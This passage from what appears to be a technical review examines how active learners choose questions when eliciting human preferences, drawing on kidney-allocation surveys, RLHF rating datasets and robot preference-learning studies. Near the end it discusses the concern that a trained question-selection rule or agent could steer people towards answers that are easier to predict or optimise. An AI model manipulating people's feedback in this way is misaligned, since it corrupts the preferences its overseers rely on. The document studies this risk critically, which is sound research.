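The researcher's design determines how often each feature value appears. In a review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018, 88% of the studies made every value of every feature equally likely, which gives rare and common combinations the same weight.

In a survey by Ono and Burden (2019), 1,583 Americans each compared 10 pairs of fictitious candidates described by 13 features. Being a woman appeared to make almost no difference for congressional candidates (−0.09 points). When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the candidates to resemble the real members of Congress, Republican women had a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage. The reweighting changed little for presidential candidates, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the other features.

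Suppose a 50-hour working week raises the share of respondents who choose a patient by 20 points in the common cases that make up 90% of those at a hospital. In the other 10%, where the patient is raising young children alone, it lowers the share by 10 points, perhaps because respondents suspect that the patient is rarely at home. The true average effect is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = 17 points, but a survey with equal numbers of both kinds of case would give 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5 points.

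| Share of rare cases in the questions | Estimated average effect (points) |
|---|---|
| 10%, as at the hospital | 17 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 67% | 0 |
| 90% | −7 |

The error arises only because the survey contains too many single parents who work long hours. Such people are plausible, so removing absurd combinations would not correct it.

A learner that favours unusual cases can make the same mistake if its model gives each feature a single effect. If it asked about equal numbers of common and rare cases, it would estimate an effect of 5 points for everyone, which is 15 too low in common cases and 15 too high in rare ones. With random reference questions, the same model would estimate 17 points, which is 3 too low in common cases and 27 too high in rare ones. Averaged over the hospital's patients, the error is 15 points with equal numbers and 5.4 with random questions, but the error for the single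 parents is larger with random questions.

Oversampling rare cases does no such harm if the learner models the interaction by letting the effect of working hours depend on whether the patient is a single parent. It then correctly estimates 20 points for one group and −10 for the other, whatever the mix of questions, and can recover the true average by weighting them 90 to 10. De la Cuesta and colleagues propose this kind of correction for completed surveys. Their model allows every pair of features to interact and then weights the results by how often each combination occurs in the population of interest.

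The correction makes the estimate of the overall average less precise. Suppose a learner can ask 200 questions, each equally informative about the effect in its own kind of case. Random selection would yield about 180 questions about common cases and 20 about rare ones. If the learner asked 100 of each, it would have five times as many answers about single parents, but it would need about 330 questions, split the same way, to estimate the overall average as precisely as 200 random ones would. That may be a good trade for a hospital that wants to treat unusual patients correctly.

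The learner must also include the right interactions between features. Seven features form 21 pairs, and the effect of one pair may depend on a third feature.

Close calls also change averages, even when features don't interact. An advantage changes more choices when the patients are otherwise nearly equal, so a feature will seem to matter more in a session full of close calls than in a session of random cases, although the person values it equally in both. Anyone comparing the two sessions should compare the fitted weights rather than the raw percentages.

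Both corrections assume that people answer unusual questions as faithfully as ordinary ones. If respondents don't find single parents with 50-hour weeks believable, the estimate of −10 points will be wrong, and weighting it correctly will not fix it.

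## Asking the same people again: how stable the answers are

Researchers can rarely compare survey answers with real choices, but they can always ask a question twice. Test-retest agreement is how often a person gives the same answer both times. Agreement should be low when people find the options nearly equal, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that something is distorting the answers.

### How much agreement to expect

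Under the logistic response model, someone who picks A with probability p has a 2p(1 − p) chance of contradicting themselves when asked twice, by picking A and then B or B and then A. This chance is 2% at p = 0.99, 18% at p = 0.9 and 50% at p = 0.5.

That is exactly twice the Fisher information about the utility difference. People therefore contradict themselves most on the questions whose answers give a learner the most information about how far apart two patients are. If the contradictions follow the formula, the learner already accounts for them. They become a problem if people are less consistent than the formula predicts, or inconsistent in some other way.

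The kidney studies repeat each question many times and report stability, the share of a person's answers that match the one they gave most often. The minimum is 50%, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would average about 62% over ten repetitions and 59% over 20. A stability of 86% is also less impressive than it sounds, because two of that person's answers to the same question would differ about 24% of the time.

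### Kidney choices over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to complete ten sessions in two weeks, each with 60 pairs of kidney patients. Every session included the same six pairs, three with an obvious answer and three meant to divide people. The researchers changed the order of the features and often swapped the patients left and right to make the repeated pairs harder to recognise. They analysed answers from 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, which showed each repeated pair twice per session.

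In the second study, stability was at least 99% for the obvious pairs and 86% to 88% for the controversial ones. One controversial pair compared a patient who would gain 10 years and had one elderly dependent with a patient who would gain 20 years and had none. Across all sessions, 53% of the answers favoured the first patient. Stability would have been about 59% if each person had been undecided. It was 86%, so most people had a fairly settled answer but disagreed with one another.

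Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs. For controversial pairs, the paper's abstract reports that 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice, while the averages for individual pairs imply a range of 10% to 14%.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Leaving out the fastest answers did not raise stability, and on controversial pairs people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair above, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on the others. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since one obvious pair differed on all five features and still had a stability of 99%.

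How close the two patients were in score was a better explanation. The researchers fitted weights to each person's answers and calculated how far apart the two patients' total scores were. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. Some of this correlation may come from the method, because the fit included the repeated pairs, and switching answers on a pair pulls its two patients' fitted scores together. A later study left the repeated pairs out of the fit and still found that answers were less stable on harder pairs.

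Boerstler and colleagues point out that a learner needs answers to hard cases to find where a person's choices switch, but those answers are less stable. In 50 questions like the controversial pairs, about seven answers would differ from the person's usual choice, compared with fewer than one in 50 questions like the obvious pairs.

The harm those seven do depends on the source of the inconsistency. In the earlier simulations, the mutual-information rule performed well under response noise but gained almost nothing under preference noise. Both kinds of noise make answers unstable when the options are close, so the stability figures can't distinguish them.

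### Whether the weights change

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average. Much of the disagreement arises because 60 answers are too few to determine a model precisely. Even a simulated respondent who followed a fixed rule without error reached only 89%. The researchers treat the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people change how they decide. However, someone who followed the same rule throughout but occasionally made a mistake would also fall short of 89%.

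In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study of the same kind. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, including six pairs that appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The 404 were only a third of those who had passed the attention checks, and the people who dropped out may have been less consistent.

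The researchers classed 202 people as having unstable models by splitting the group at the median, so about half had to fall on each side. The count therefore doesn't show that half of the participants changed their preferences.

The time between sessions gives better evidence of drift. If the models differed only because of noise, they would disagree as much after two days as after eight. Disagreement grew with that gap, but the correlation was only 0.12. There is probably a slight drift, at least over a week or so, on top of a good deal of noise.

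The drift took different forms. People whose answers were stable tended to start with fairly simple models and rely more and more on their most important feature. Another 153 people were below the median in the stability of both their answers and their models. They used more features, and the importance of each feature changed the most from session to session.

Their choices were also harder to predict. Neural networks trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for these 153 people than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time, even a model that always predicts their usual choice will be wrong 14% of the time.

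Predictions for the unstable group got worse over time, which is a stronger sign that preferences were changing. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate rose significantly in three of four comparisons. For models trained on the first session, though, the rise was smaller than the existing gap of about 10 points between the two groups.

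### A change of mind or an arbitrary change

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow "legitimate" changes in a person's answers, such as those that come from reflection, and ignore arbitrary ones caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. They conclude that it is often impossible to distinguish the two using only the person's choices.

For example, if the people who came to rely on one feature had worked out what mattered most to them, a learner should give more weight to their later answers, but to their earlier ones if they had grown tired and wanted an easy rule.

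The order of a person's answers gives some evidence of why they differ. Someone who picks A the first five times and B the next five has probably switched, while someone who alternates is more likely to be nearly indifferent. But a tired respondent can also adopt a new rule and keep to it, so a lasting switch may not reflect careful thought.

Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons. They asked participants who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them. These reports matched the fitted models least well among people with stable answers, who seemed to base their decisions on a few features while saying that more mattered. The evidence is weak, because the difference was borderline and two other comparisons, based on rankings and written explanations, showed no clear difference. If the result holds, the most stable answers don't always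 best match what people say they care about.

General principles may be more stable than particular judgments. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, showed 530 people the description each had written two years earlier of how an AI system should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. In the same study, people talked to four chatbots at once, then rated and ranked them. The highest-rated chatbot was also the highest-ranked only 69% of the time.

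These two percentages aren't directly comparable. It is easier to agree with a statement you once wrote than to write the same one again. The chatbots' average ratings were also within about 10 points of each other on a 100-point scale, so probably many people were choosing between chatbots they liked about equally. Still, the contrast fits the earlier suggestion that people's values are more stable than how they apply them.

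### Four kinds of answer

In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of repeated measurement to the ratings that developers use to train language models. They take the term "non-attitude" from Converse's work on political surveys and sort answers into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Main sign | Recommended response |
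|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference | Changes when the question is repeated | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment built from whatever stands out at the time | Changes with the wording | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task or its terms | Makes no sense given the content, or differs between groups who read the terms differently | Fix the task or screen the raters |
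| Genuine preference | A real attitude, possibly not yet firm | Mostly consistent | Use it for training |

The categories are useful because they call for different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart in practice. Someone who is truly indifferent between two kidney patients will also change their answer when asked again, and so will someone who cares deeply about both and finds the choice agonising. Both would count as having no attitude by the table's main sign, which is a changed answer.

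### Repeated ratings of identical replies

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for contradictions in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had asked 1,500 people to rate the models' replies on a slider that recorded scores from 1 to 100.

The search found 44 cases in which one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of them (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

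The 57% is a share of cases the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so it does not measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. Measuring that would require knowing how many repeated ratings of identical replies agreed.

The classification also relied heavily on the researchers' view of the content. They decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, and classed all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They cite the strong link between content and category as support for the scheme, but they had assigned the categories partly by content.

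Some of the repeats may be identical replies rated at the same time, rather than the same reply rated on different occasions. After the first turn of a PRISM conversation, people saw two replies from the same model on one screen and rated both, and a model can easily produce the same short reply twice. Several of the published examples come from the middle of a conversation, including a message thanking the model for its advice, and the same exchange seems unlikely to have arisen on two separate occasions. If the two replies appeared side by side, the different scores might reflect confusion about a duplicate rather than a changed preference. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which an untouched slider might record if it started in the middle.

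### Similar prompts and different scores

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people scored how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven such pairs and judged three to be equivalent. Within those three pairs, a person's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of comparisons and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

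The average hides large differences between the pairs:

| Pair | Average scores | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6 and 6 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48 and 49 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 80 and 65 | 24% |

The two app prompts had almost the same average score, so the differences between each person's two scores nearly cancelled out, as noise would. The difference between the reactor prompts looks more like a systematic shift, because one wording scored 15 points higher on average.

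But the reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A reader could reasonably find the first more sinister. Similarly, only one of the two app prompts says that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses. A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent. Li and colleagues also made their prompts by rewriting each original at 11 levels of harm and keeping up to two versions of each, so some similar prompts may differ in harm by design.

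Even with perfectly equivalent prompts, the comparison would need a baseline, because people who scored the same prompt twice would sometimes give different scores. Only differences beyond that baseline could be due to wording. Ghafouri and colleagues added a survey with reworded questions, but it had only 15 participants.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the more inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. They simulated panels of five raters, using a score of 50 to divide harmful from harmless. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add these two results, which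 total 28 prompts, but only the first measures the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable because it doesn't use repeated ratings. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly grouped prompts. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 and every prompt about finance a 10 would look very consistent. One who sensibly scores a question about avoiding self-harm much lower than a request for methods would look less consistent.

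Raters who were consistent by this measure gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Filtering out the others could therefore make a safety system stricter by removing people who draw finer distinctions, rather than people who answer at random.

Verdicts also flip easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues chose borderline prompts. Nearly two-thirds were written for the middle three of the 11 harm levels. A small change in the panel can reverse a nearly even vote, just as a small change in wording can reverse one person's close judgment. A learner that selects such cases would make its results more sensitive to decisions about whose answers to keep.

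### Stable answers that are still distorted

A distortion can make answers more stable. If a sympathetic phrase adds 3 to A's utility, someone with no real preference between patients A and B will pick A 95% of the time. Their repeated answers will look like a firm preference for A, even though the phrase caused them.

The gap between titration and ping-pong values, for example, lasted through weeks of repetition. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. Two raters can each be consistent while answering different questions, if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean supportive. People who remember their earlier answers can also look more stable than they are.

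None of these studies can isolate the effect of active selection, because none used an algorithm that chose the next question based on a person's earlier answers. In the kidney studies, most pairs were random, so the repeated pairs appeared among a similar mix of cases in each session. Any influence of that mix would have recurred every time and left stability unchanged. To measure the effect of selection, researchers would have to ask people about the same pairs after an actively chosen session and after a random one, then check whether their answers had moved in a consistent direction and whether they had become less stable.

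## Studies in which a learning machine questioned people

Researchers in robotics and game playing have used active learners to question real people. Their studies are the most direct evidence on machine-selected questions, but most measured how well the machine learned its task, not whether the answers were faithful. When the researchers compared active questions with random ones, the answers came from a program or from old records.

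### Asking where models disagree

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short video clips they preferred. Kaufmann and colleagues note that researchers often cite the paper as a founding work of the method developers now use to train language models.

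The learner fitted three reward models, each to a different random sample of people's answers so far. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it would show, and each model predicted how likely a person was to prefer the first clip in each pair. The learner then showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

If the three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a pair, the variance of their predictions is 0.06. If they all predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the learner skips the pair. The variance equals the total uncertainty minus the average noise, both measured by p(1 − p), which in the first case is 0.25 − 0.19 = 0.06. The rule therefore resembles mutual information, which is the same subtraction with entropy as the measure. The rule fails when the three models agree and are all wrong, which can easily happen because they have the same design and much of the same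 data.

Most of the people were contractors. They read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. An author answered the questions for two of the eight robot tasks. For each task, the researchers trained only one agent on human answers, but several on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On most robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient.

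On some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse agents than choosing them at random. Human error on difficult pairs can't explain this, because a program gave all the answers in that comparison. The likely causes are the selection rule, which Christiano and colleagues call "a crude approximation", and chance, since each result averages only three to five runs.

Random questions can also fail if they come from the wrong set of cases. In another test that used the program's answers, the learner asked all its questions at the start of training. Some agents then learned to avoid losing points at Pong but didn't learn to score, so the rallies went on almost forever. The early clips had not covered the situations that the agents reached later.

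The agents' scores are a poor guide to whether people answered faithfully. In the driving game Enduro, people preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking, although the game gives points only for passing other cars. Their answers did not match the official goal, but the agent trained on them outscored one trained on the points themselves.

The researchers also noticed that people needed a while to understand very short clips and often found longer ones easier to compare because they gave more context. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because the clips were confusing. This fits the concern about cases shown out of context, but it is only an observation. Repeating some pairs would have shown whether people contradicted themselves more often on the confusing ones.

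### Questions that people can answer

Many robot learners chose questions by a rule called volume removal. The learner starts with many sets of weights that might describe the person. After each answer, it reduces the probability of the sets that predicted the other answer. It chooses the question that should remove the most probability in total.

Let p be the average predicted probability that the person picks A. An answer of A removes a share 1 − p of the total and an answer of B removes a share p, so the expected amount is

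p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

The volume removal score is highest when a person is equally likely to choose either option (p = 0.5), as is the case when the two options are identical. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question with identical options always gets the top score, although the answer reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the computer's search usually stops at some other question.

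In one example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. If every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, a robot that chooses its questions by volume removal may ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer would halve the range if the user could see the difference. A choice between 2 and 8 would divide the range at the same point and be far easier to answer.

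Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with mutual information. Their robot generates 500,000 pairs of random movements and asks about the pair with the highest mutual information. Identical options have zero mutual information. The robot can also subtract a penalty from each pair's score, such as one for the time an answer takes, and stop when no pair's score exceeds its penalty.

In simulations with 100 sets of weights, the machine learned faster with this rule than with volume removal on all four tasks. The simulated respondents also made far fewer wrong choices than with volume removal, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

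The researchers then tested the two active rules on people, without random questions. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. In each task, each person saw 15 questions from each rule, mixed together, and did not know which rule had produced each question. People rated the mutual-information questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say they could not tell the options apart.

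A simple rule of thumb can make a choice feel easy, so ease does not show that an answer is faithful. At the end of the simulated tasks, people compared the behaviour the robot had learned under each rule for choosing questions, and they preferred the behaviour learned from the mutual-information questions. This comparison is a better check because it tests whether people endorse what the robot learned, which few other studies do.

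The study cannot show whether the questions changed what people wanted. Each person answered questions chosen by both rules in one session, so any effect of one rule's questions could have carried over to the answers to the other's and to the final comparison. Participants also ranked the features before the first question, a step the researchers included to encourage consistent answers. If people partly build their preferences while answering, the ranking may have already settled some of those preferences.

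### Invented cases and a limit on strangeness

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem to explain why a learner might need to invent cases. Someone who wants to minimize deaths and someone who refuses to redirect harm towards others will agree whenever one track is empty. They disagree when there are people on both tracks and the trolley is heading for the larger group. Such situations are rare, so a learner that relies on real examples may never be able to distinguish the two kinds of person.

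The learner first explores an environment at random and builds a model of how likely a sequence of events is. It then constructs four sequences. One maximizes disagreement among its reward models, another has the highest predicted reward, a third has the lowest, and the fourth differs most from anything the user has already labelled. The sequence with the highest predicted reward is meant to expose mistakes, because the user may see that it is bad. The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the learner refits its models and starts again.

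To keep the sequences from becoming too strange, the learner adds a penalty for improbable events:

score = usefulness + λ × log(probability)

Suppose an odd sequence has a usefulness of 5 and a probability of 1 in 1,000, while an ordinary one has a usefulness of 3 and a probability of 1 in 10. With natural logarithms and λ = 0.1, the scores are about 4.3 and 2.8, so the learner shows the odd sequence. With λ = 1, the scores are about −1.9 and 0.7, so it shows the ordinary one.

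The best λ varied between tasks. In a car-racing game, the learner did best when it showed only sequences that were possible under its model of the game. An intermediate value worked best for recognizing handwritten digits. In a navigation task, the researchers had placed a trap where agents in training would rarely go, so the learner had to ignore realism to find it. The learner came to recognize every unsafe position, while agents whose learners saw only real training trips failed 75% of the time.

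That advantage depended on conditions in use differing from those in training. When the researchers tested the navigation and digit learners under training conditions, invented cases worked no better than real ones, and sometimes worse. A hospital that expects its future patients to resemble its current ones would therefore have less reason to ask about invented patients.

A simulated user gave every answer in these experiments, so they can't show how quickly human answers become less faithful as cases become stranger, which a designer would need to know to choose λ. The digit task was similar to the one on which people had done badly in 1992, but a program supplied the labels. In the car-racing game, even a high λ produced sequences that the researchers found incomprehensible, and they had to start each sequence from a real scene and restrict the search further.

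Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the approach with people. Their agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional world while avoiding hazards such as falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring this world so that a program could learn to simulate it. One contractor then judged 500 simulated clips of random movements by drawing a curve that showed how well the agent was doing at each moment. In a second round, one contractor judged 200 clips that the program had optimized to get very high or very low scores from its reward model.

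The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. In the version with the cliff edge, the whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than conventional training. These figures measure the agent's performance. The contractors were told to score clips by the distance to the nearest apple and to any danger, so their curves did not express their own preferences. The random clips always came first and both rounds trained the same kind of model, so the results don't show whether people judged the optimized clips less accurately.

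### A response model with a best distance

The standard response model predicts that answers become more reliable as options become more different. Nadagouda and colleagues propose a different relationship. They represent the person's ideal as a point in a space of items and assume that the person prefers the closer of two items. The noise in judging an item grows with the square of its distance from the ideal. If A is at distance a and B at distance b, then

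P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)), where f = (b² − a²) / (σ√(a⁴ + b⁴))

and σ sets the overall amount of noise. The table compares this formula with the standard one for pairs that share a midpoint. The person's ideal is 1 unit from that midpoint, on A's side, and σ is 0.3. The standard column uses f = b² − a².

| Distance between A and B | Picks A, standard model | Picks A, new model |
|---|---|---|
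| 0.2 | 60% | 71% |
| 2 | 98% | 97% |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 71% |

Under the new model, a person finds the third pair as hard as the first because both of its items are far from anything they want. The learner centres each pair on its current estimate of the person's ideal and separates the two items along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. It then calculates the distance between them that would make the answer most predictable if the person's ideal were known. This distance is moderate, which limits the pull towards extreme cases.

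The model's accuracy depends on its assumption about when people answer reliably. Nadagouda and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data, a simulated robot, and one person's stored choices from a dataset of Reddit summaries. They measured how accurately and quickly the learner estimated preferences, but did not compare the model's formula for reliability with how often people contradict themselves at each distance.

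When an experiment replays a real person's stored choices, each answer stays the same whatever questions the learner asked before it. The experiment will therefore find no context effect, even if a live session would produce a large one.

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. Its respondents were simulated from people's ratings of words and images. Its learner needed 1,310 single labels or 191 rankings of four words to classify words as positive or negative with 75% accuracy. Live participants took about 4.4 seconds per label and 17.3 seconds per ranking, so the labels would take about 95 minutes and the rankings 55. Rankings cut the number of questions by 85% but the time by only about 42%, so counting only the questions exaggerates how much effort a method saves.

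Gopalakrishnan and Soni (2020), in *Let Me At Least Learn What You Really Like*, aimed to handle "noisy humans", but they questioned a program that added random errors to its ratings. Randomly selected questions worked fairly well with this program, though not as well as actively selected ones.

Two recent studies of language models also fail to show how human annotators would respond to actively chosen pairs. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a learner that chooses a prompt and two responses to compare. It picks the prompt for which some pair of responses differs most from the comparisons it has already made. It then picks the response with the highest predicted value and a second that might turn out to be better. The researchers tested it on synthetic preferences, and their guarantees assume that answers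 follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Oh and colleagues, whose active rule rarely beat random selection, used AI judges.

### Telling people what to look at

*Asking Smarter Questions* assumes that people teaching a robot attend to some features and neglect others. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee might keep it well away from a laptop but think little about how close it comes to a person. The robot looks for signs of such neglect in the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, treats the importance of distance from people as unknown, and assumes that irrelevant objects hardly matter. It then uses mutual information to choose its questions, and so asks about movements that differ mainly in how close they come to a person.

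The robot can also tell the user which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. The response model then sets β to zero for every other feature, which means the robot assumes the user ignored those features completely.

The researchers tested both ideas on 12 people. Each person answered 80 questions, split equally between questions with and without the improved starting estimate, and with and without an explanation. Both changes significantly improved what the robot learned, and they worked best together. People found the questions easier and their purpose clearer with an explanation. But they did not feel significantly better able to tell the robot what it needed to know, and they showed no clear preference for the explained versions.

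The user study used only active questions, and random questions appeared only in simulations. The researchers told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person, then showed them three examples of good behaviour. Because participants answered according to this goal rather than their own preferences, the researchers could score the results against a known goal. However, the study measured how well people could apply that goal and could not detect a change in what they wanted.

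An instruction to focus on one feature strongly influences the answer. It helps people with an assigned goal notice a detail they might have missed, but on a moral question it could lead them to think the detail is important. For example, people might give more weight to a kidney patient's dependents simply because the program had specifically asked about them.

The learner can also go wrong if people don't follow the instruction. Suppose a respondent values each dependent at 0.3 and each year of waiting at 0.1. The program asks them to focus on dependents when choosing between a patient who has one more dependent and another who has waited five years longer. The respondent considers both features anyway and picks the patient with the extra dependent only 45% of the time. A learner that ignores waiting will estimate the value of a dependent at −0.2, as if having one counted against a patient.

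Even when people do follow the instruction, their answers don't show how to balance the chosen feature against the others, which is the main thing to learn for a hospital. In the simulations, the standard method eventually gave worse results with explanations than without them. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the feature.

### Algorithms built to steer answers

Dezfouli and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm that, unlike these learners, was designed to change people's answers. They found that it could steer people's choices in simple tasks.

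Experiments with images show a similar effect on perception. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), people briefly saw a picture and had to choose between two wrong labels. An algorithm had altered the picture to resemble one of the two, and people chose that label more often than chance. The alteration therefore shifted their answers systematically as well as making the picture harder to recognize. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that such changes affect people far less than they affect machines.

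Someone forced to choose between two wrong labels is a little like a respondent with no preference who must pick a patient, because a small influence can decide the answer in both cases. But the algorithm in the image experiments searched for changes that would favour a particular answer. A learner that maximizes mutual information does not score a question by which answer it gets, so its objective does not favour pushing the respondent towards patient A. Experiments on steering show what deliberate optimization can achieve, but they are weak evidence of how far a learner will shift answers by accident.

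The difference could shrink if designers trained the selection rule itself, for example by adjusting it over thousands of sessions so that the final model best predicted each person's last few answers. A sequence of questions that led people to decide everything by waiting time would then score very well, because it would make them easy to predict. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a related concern, that an agent may have an incentive to manipulate people into giving feedback that is easier to optimize.

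### The missing experiment

Active questions might make people's answers less faithful and still produce a better model, because each answer carries more information. Comparing the accuracy of active and random learners therefore would not show whether active questions distort answers, even if people answered both learners' questions. The laptop-bag survey asked real people both adaptive and fixed questions, but its estimates do not separate any distortion of the answers from estimation bias.

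These studies, like the repeated kidney surveys, still lack an experiment in which people are randomly assigned to actively selected or random questions and then all answer the same target questions. Neither learner would choose the target questions, so any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance would have to come from the earlier questions.

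## Safeguards in choosing and presenting questions

A designer can prevent some distortions before anyone answers by changing which questions the learner picks or how the screen presents them. Researchers have tried only a few of these measures on people answering an active learner's questions. The case for the rest comes from the experiments on order, range and wording, so a survey team should pilot those measures before relying on them.

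### A penalty for strange cases

A learner will ask about fewer patients whom nobody meets if its score includes a charge for strangeness:

score = information − λ × oddness

The number λ sets how much information the learner gives up to avoid an odd case. One measure of oddness is how rare the less common patient in the pair is in the hospital's records. The table measures oddness in powers of ten, so a patient 10,000 times rarer than a typical one has an oddness of 4. The frequencies are invented, and the information figures are for the earlier learner, which had no information on whether dependents count.

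| Query | Information (bits) | Times rarer than a typical patient | Oddness | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has 2 more dependents, B has waited 3 more years | 0.016 | 1 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| A has 4 more dependents, B has waited 6 more years | 0.062 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| A has 10 more dependents, B has waited 15 more years | 0.315 | 10,000 | 4 | −0.085 | −0.485 |

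With no penalty, the learner picks the query with ten more dependents. It picks the one with four at λ = 0.1 and the one with two at λ = 0.2. The penalty reduces efficiency, because the learner needs roughly five answers to the query with four to get as much information as from one answer to the query with ten, if people answer both equally well.

The program has to estimate how often combinations of features occur. A 50-hour working week and no expected gain in life may each be fairly common among patients, while hardly anyone has both. A penalty based on each feature separately would not reflect how rare the combination is.

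Rarity is also an imperfect guide to whether people can judge a case. For example, someone with six young children is rare but easy to picture. A pilot study could ask people how easily they can imagine patients at several levels of oddness, and use the answers to set λ. So far the evidence for such a penalty comes from simulations by Reddy and colleagues.

### Counting how reliably people will answer

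Mutual information already subtracts the noise that the response model predicts. A designer can replace that prediction with a measurement, such as how often people contradict themselves on similar pairs. This protects against treating erratic answers as informative, but it requires a pilot study.

Allowing for noise in the answers does not replace a penalty on odd questions. Suppose half of all answers about the patient with ten more dependents were no better than coin tosses. The information in that query would fall from 0.315 to 0.074 bits, which is still more than the 0.062 bits in the query about the patient with four more. Noise alone is therefore a weak reason to avoid strange cases. The stronger reason is that strange cases may shift answers systematically, and repeating the questions would not reveal the shift.

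*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that trains a four-legged robot to walk by asking people to compare pairs of gaits. People can answer "can't decide", and the system uses those answers to predict which pairs they can tell apart. It then favours those pairs when choosing what to ask.

The researchers showed five people 105 pairs of videos and asked which gait in each pair was closer to a reference video. People could not decide on about 60% of the most evenly matched pairs, but could always decide once the difference was large enough. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the most evenly matched pairs. The "can't decide" button seems to have let people skip many pairs on which they would otherwise have guessed. But the reference video gave every pair a correct answer, which a choice between kidney patients does not have.

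The main tests of the method used a simulated annotator that could not decide whenever the difference fell below a fixed threshold. At the strictest of the three main thresholds, a version that did not reward the robot for learning distinguishable gaits needed more than three times as many questions as the full method. The result depends on people having such a threshold.

Other learners use a formula to account for reliability, as Nadagouda and colleagues do by favouring pairs at a moderate distance. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues weigh the information in a question against the effort of answering it. All these adjustments push the learner towards easy questions, and pushing too hard prevents it from locating the point where a person's choices switch.

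### Limits on close calls, and different starting points

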